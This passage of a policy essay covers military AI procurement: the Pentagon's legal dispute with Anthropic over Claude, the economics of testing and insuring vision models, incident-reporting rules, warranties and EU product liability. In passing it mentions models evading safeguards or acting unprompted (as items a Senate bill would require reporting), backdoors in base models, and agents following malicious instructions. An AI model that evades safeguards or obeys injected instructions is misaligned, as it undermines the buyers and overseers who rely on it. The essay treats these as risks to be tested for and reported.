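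Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. But two of the news reports they link to about the difficulty of removing Claude are from March, so they are weak evidence about the situation in October. Neither side has published test results comparing the old and new models on the same military tasks.

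Approving a new product took longer than planned even for unclassified work. OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). A model also needs connections to other software to be useful. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of agents and email access rather than its models.

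The legal position is unsettled because the Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside one designation. She found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no stated basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

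On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law doesn't treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published on 20 November, said the full court would probably grant one. Until a court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the law at issue in the Washington case.

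Michael said that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, and that it now wants several. Having several models makes it easier to carry on when a supplier leaves or falls behind, provided that staff keep the alternatives tested and connected. The research on correlated errors suggests that having several will help less when the models are wrong.

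## Who pays for checks, who reports failures and who is liable

An army can keep several suppliers available only if enough good ones stay in the market. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained why good sellers might leave. In his main example, the seller of a used car knows whether it is reliable but the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers the price of an average car. Owners of better cars then keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, and the next buyer offers less.

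The same could happen with recognition models. Suppose a carefully made model is worth $100,000 to the army and costs $80,000 to supply, while a carelessly made one is worth $40,000 and costs $30,000. If half the models on offer are carelessly made and the army can't tell which, it will pay at most the average value, $70,000. Careful firms would lose $10,000 on every sale, so they would leave the market or stop being careful. With these figures, careful firms would stay only if they made at least two-thirds of the models on offer.

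Akerlof assumed that sellers know how good their products are. But a start-up that never photographed snow may not know that its model fails in snow, so punishing dishonest sellers isn't enough. Buyers also learn about a product by using it, but they are unlikely to discover a backdoor or a very rare failure that way.

A reliable test would help, because the army could then pay $100,000 for any model that passed. A careful firm would earn $20,000 per sale before paying for the test. Suppose the test costs $200,000:

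| Number of sales | Test cost per sale | Profit per sale after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $40,000 | −$20,000 |
| 10 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 100 | $2,000 | $18,000 |
| 1,000 | $200 | $19,800 |

When sellers must pay for a compulsory test, a firm with five customers loses money even if its model is as good as that of a firm with a thousand. If 20 firms make good models and 12 of them expect fewer than ten sales, those 12 leave the market and the army has eight suppliers. The remaining eight are no better than the 12 that left, and they face less competition on price.

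### Sharing the cost of tests

The army could pay for the tests. Small firms could then afford to compete, and the testers would not be paid by the company they are judging. But the army would also be paying to test models with no real chance of passing, so it would need a cheap first round to screen them out.

American civilian agencies gained a right to run such tests when a new clause for AI purchases took effect on 19 October 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages many of the government's shared contracts, wrote the clause. Under it, the government may run automated assessments of a supplier's language model and suspend its use at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause is too new to have much of a track record, and the right is useful only to an agency with testers and a budget. Mass General Brigham's silent trial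 of Epic's sepsis model produced results, but a small hospital could hardly afford to repeat it.

Ten buyers of the same model could split a $200,000 test and pay $20,000 each. Governments sometimes publish test results for free, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did for DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. Any buyer can use that finding, although the centre was comparing foreign models with its own country's. A government is less likely to publish tests of a twenty-person company's model. Each private buyer has a reason to wait for someone else to pay, and an army may not want to share a list of its drone's weaknesses.

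A shared test facility saves each firm from building its own. NATO's start-up programme, DIANA, chose 150 companies for its 2026 group and offered each €100,000 and access to around 200 test centres. Those figures don't measure whether the products became more reliable.

Buyers can also check more strictly where a failure would do more harm. A test that cuts the chance of a $10 million accident from 5% to 2% is worth up to $300,000, but the same reduction for a $100,000 accident is worth only up to $3,000. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products, partly follows this principle. Most makers may assess their own products, but "important" products face stricter procedures, and the European Commission can require a certificate for "critical" ones. The Act also lets inspectors buy products under a cover identity, as GAO did with chips. These requirements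 don't apply until 11 December 2027, so they have no results yet. The Act's categories depend mainly on a product's core function, but the harm an AI model can do depends on its use, since the same vision model could count sheep or identify tanks.

Insurance is another way to reward care. An insurer has to charge at least $50,000 to cover a 1% chance of a $5 million claim, and at least $200,000 if the chance is 4%. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling cover designed by Armilla, a Canadian company, which can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Other insurers have become more cautious, and since January 2026 standard wording has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Neither development shows whether insured models fail less often. Ordinary policies also tend to exclude war, and one flaw in a popular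 foundation model could cause claims from many customers at once.

### Reporting failures

A buyer that learns about a failure elsewhere can avoid repeating it, but no single reporting scheme covers AI failures. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cyber-security agency, ENISA, sets out the European deadlines below. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes the proposed American rule.

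| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | Makers of connected products sold in the EU | Security flaws under attack and severe security incidents | Warning in 24 hours, more detail in 72 |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of the largest AI models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
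| US medical-device rules | Device makers | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Usually 30 days |
| Pentagon cyber rules | Contractors and subcontractors holding defence-related CUI | Cyber incidents | 72 hours |
| Proposed rule for other US agencies | Contractors handling CUI | Unauthorised access to it | 72 hours |
| GSA's AI clause | Contractors supplying AI | Changes that make a model materially worse | Seven days |

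None of these rules clearly requires the drone's start-up to tell the army that its model misses vehicles in snow. GSA's clause comes closest, but it doesn't govern the Pentagon's drone contract, and the prime contractor has to pass it on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued during the consultation that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This is sensible for privacy, but for reliability it leaves out a firm that supplies a model file and never sees government data, even though that firm determines how well the model works.

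The European scheme has been running since September, when ENISA opened a single website for reports (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). Each notification goes to a national cyber-security team and to ENISA. The maker must also tell affected users. Its final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for an incident.

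The Act exempts products "developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence purposes". A start-up that sold a vision model to farmers would have to report attacks on the model, but probably not attacks on a version it had fine-tuned only for the army. The Act also exempts medical devices covered by the EU's device regulations, because those regulations set separate rules. Member states may set extra security requirements for defence purchases, so their armies can write a reporting duty into contracts.

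Public databases fill some of the gaps in failure reporting. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news coverage, so it's more likely to record a chatbot scandal than a failure known only to a supplier and one customer.

A small firm may also have financial reasons to stay silent. Suppose the start-up finds a serious flaw, and reporting it would cost the firm a $2 million contract. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the army will find out and impose a $5 million penalty, an expected cost of $500,000. With a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to make reporting cheaper. But a company worth $3 million can't lose more than that, so silence would cost it more than reporting only if the chance of discovery exceeded two-thirds. Many people would report anyway, out of conscience or fear of prosecution, but a buyer shouldn't depend on it.

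The Cyber Resilience Act makes it slightly less risky for makers to report flaws. A notification does not in itself increase the maker's liability, and small firms can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. Other breaches of the reporting duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The army could go further by promising not to cancel a contract over a promptly reported flaw and by helping to pay for the repair. The rule that lets some contractors recover the cost of replacing fake chips is a precedent for such help.

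American contractors object mostly to the short deadline and the paperwork. Starks reports that the proposed rule originally gave contractors eight hours to report and now gives them 72, but the Aerospace Industries Association wants 30 days. The US Chamber of Commerce complained that contractors would still have to report to separate contacts at each agency. A single reporting point would matter most to companies with no compliance department. Seventy-two hours is reasonable for a first warning if the investigation can follow later.

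Developers may also worry about sharing warnings with competitors. A Senate press release on Capitol Releases says that existing law covers sharing information about cyber threats but gives AI developers no comparable framework for risks specific to AI. The bill it announces would protect such cooperation from antitrust claims.

### The Banks and Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed reporting duties for the Pentagon's AI suppliers. Vincent (2026) describes the bill in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations, under which companies would have to:

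- report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery
- report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue is material
- describe their security practices, who has access to the weights, and past cases of models evading safeguards or acting unprompted
- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete.

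These duties go beyond computer security, since a model's own behaviour could require a report. However, the seven days for reporting start only when the company discovers that the problem is material, so a slow internal review delays the report. Defence contractors took months to tell the military about suspect chips.

The bill covers only companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. That could include the four AI developers that won contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025, but not the start-up that supplies the drone's model, which has no Pentagon contract. The threshold spares small firms from certifying every 90 days, but it also means that a bad model in 60,000 cheap drones could go unreported. A simpler duty to report only serious failures, which the prime contractor would pass down to small suppliers, would cover that case.

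A related House proposal, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026), has no minimum contract value. It would have the Pentagon issue guidance on insider threats to contractors that work on its AI systems, but following the guidance would be voluntary and there is no reporting duty. In November other lawmakers proposed a federal review board for cyber security and AI, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the board worked like those that investigate air crashes, it could publish lessons that no single supplier would volunteer.

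### Warranties and lawsuits in the United States

A warranty is a seller's promise about a product, with a remedy if the promise is broken. American sales law normally implies a warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but sellers can exclude it, and courts don't always treat software as goods. Commercial software licences usually exclude it and cap damages, often at the fees paid. Under such a cap, a buyer that paid $100,000 could recover no more than that for a $5 million loss. OWLv2 and PyTorch are both licensed "as is", so the start-up has little chance of recovering anything from their developers.

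The US government's traditional terms for commercial purchases are somewhat better for the buyer. They include a warranty of fitness for the purpose described in the contract, but generally exclude liability for consequential losses, such as a mission that fails because of a defect. If the government terminates an order for cause, GSA's new AI clause caps the contractor's contribution to the cost of removing its AI at 25% of the order's value.

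The army can negotiate a more specific warranty. It could require the model to find 95% of vehicles in an agreed secret test, and oblige the start-up to retrain the model or refund the price if it finds fewer than 90% in a later test. This promise would cost careless firms more, so a firm's willingness to make it is evidence of quality. But the warranty is worthless if the start-up goes bankrupt.

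People injured by military equipment face a further obstacle, the government contractor defence. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards against the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

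1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

A start-up selling a finished commercial model may struggle to meet the first condition, because the government didn't approve a detailed design and nobody can fully specify how to recognise a tank. A supplier could therefore be more exposed to lawsuits when it sells a commercial product than when it builds to a military specification. The third condition encourages a supplier to disclose the dangers it knows about, but gives it no reason to look for others.

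In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. The bill wouldn't help the buyer of a drone that fails to detect a vehicle, because that failure isn't a hacking incident.

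### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European Union rules on defective products will cover software from 9 December 2026. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive's introduction treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. The rules also cover hosted services, as Pliauskaite (2024) notes in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*.

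Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data that isn't used purely for work. A patient harmed by a faulty AI scanner could sue its maker, but the hospital couldn't use the directive to recover the price of the scanner. The directive also excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its clients to bear any losses caused by its AI agent.

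Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive has no defence exemption listed in its article on scope. A civilian hit by a falling army drone could in principle claim compensation from the manufacturer, but the army couldn't use the directive to claim for the drone itself.

If the start-up's model caused the crash, the civilian could seek full compensation from either the prime or the start-up, and neither could avoid this liability by contract. But the prime may agree not to recover its share from a small software supplier. The EU generally counts a firm as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, so a twenty-person start-up would usually qualify. Such an agreement gives the prime, which has more money, a stronger reason to test the model.

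Good records also become more valuable. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the maker doesn't comply. A court can also presume a defect where one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Test results and a documented history of the model make it easier for the maker to rebut either presumption.

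The maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That might protect a start-up if no known method could have detected a backdoor in its base model, but not if it skipped a scan that would have found the backdoor. The start-up also remains liable for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply safety updates. Free software developed outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product is liable for defects the software causes in that product.

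Each country has to write the directive into its own law. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Until Austria passes the law, an injured Austrian generally can't rely on the directive against a private company.

A second EU law would have covered fault-based claims, partly by making it easier to prove that an AI system caused the harm. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provided enough regulation (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the AI Act mainly sets duties and fines. It gives injured people no right to compensation and doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for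 military purposes.
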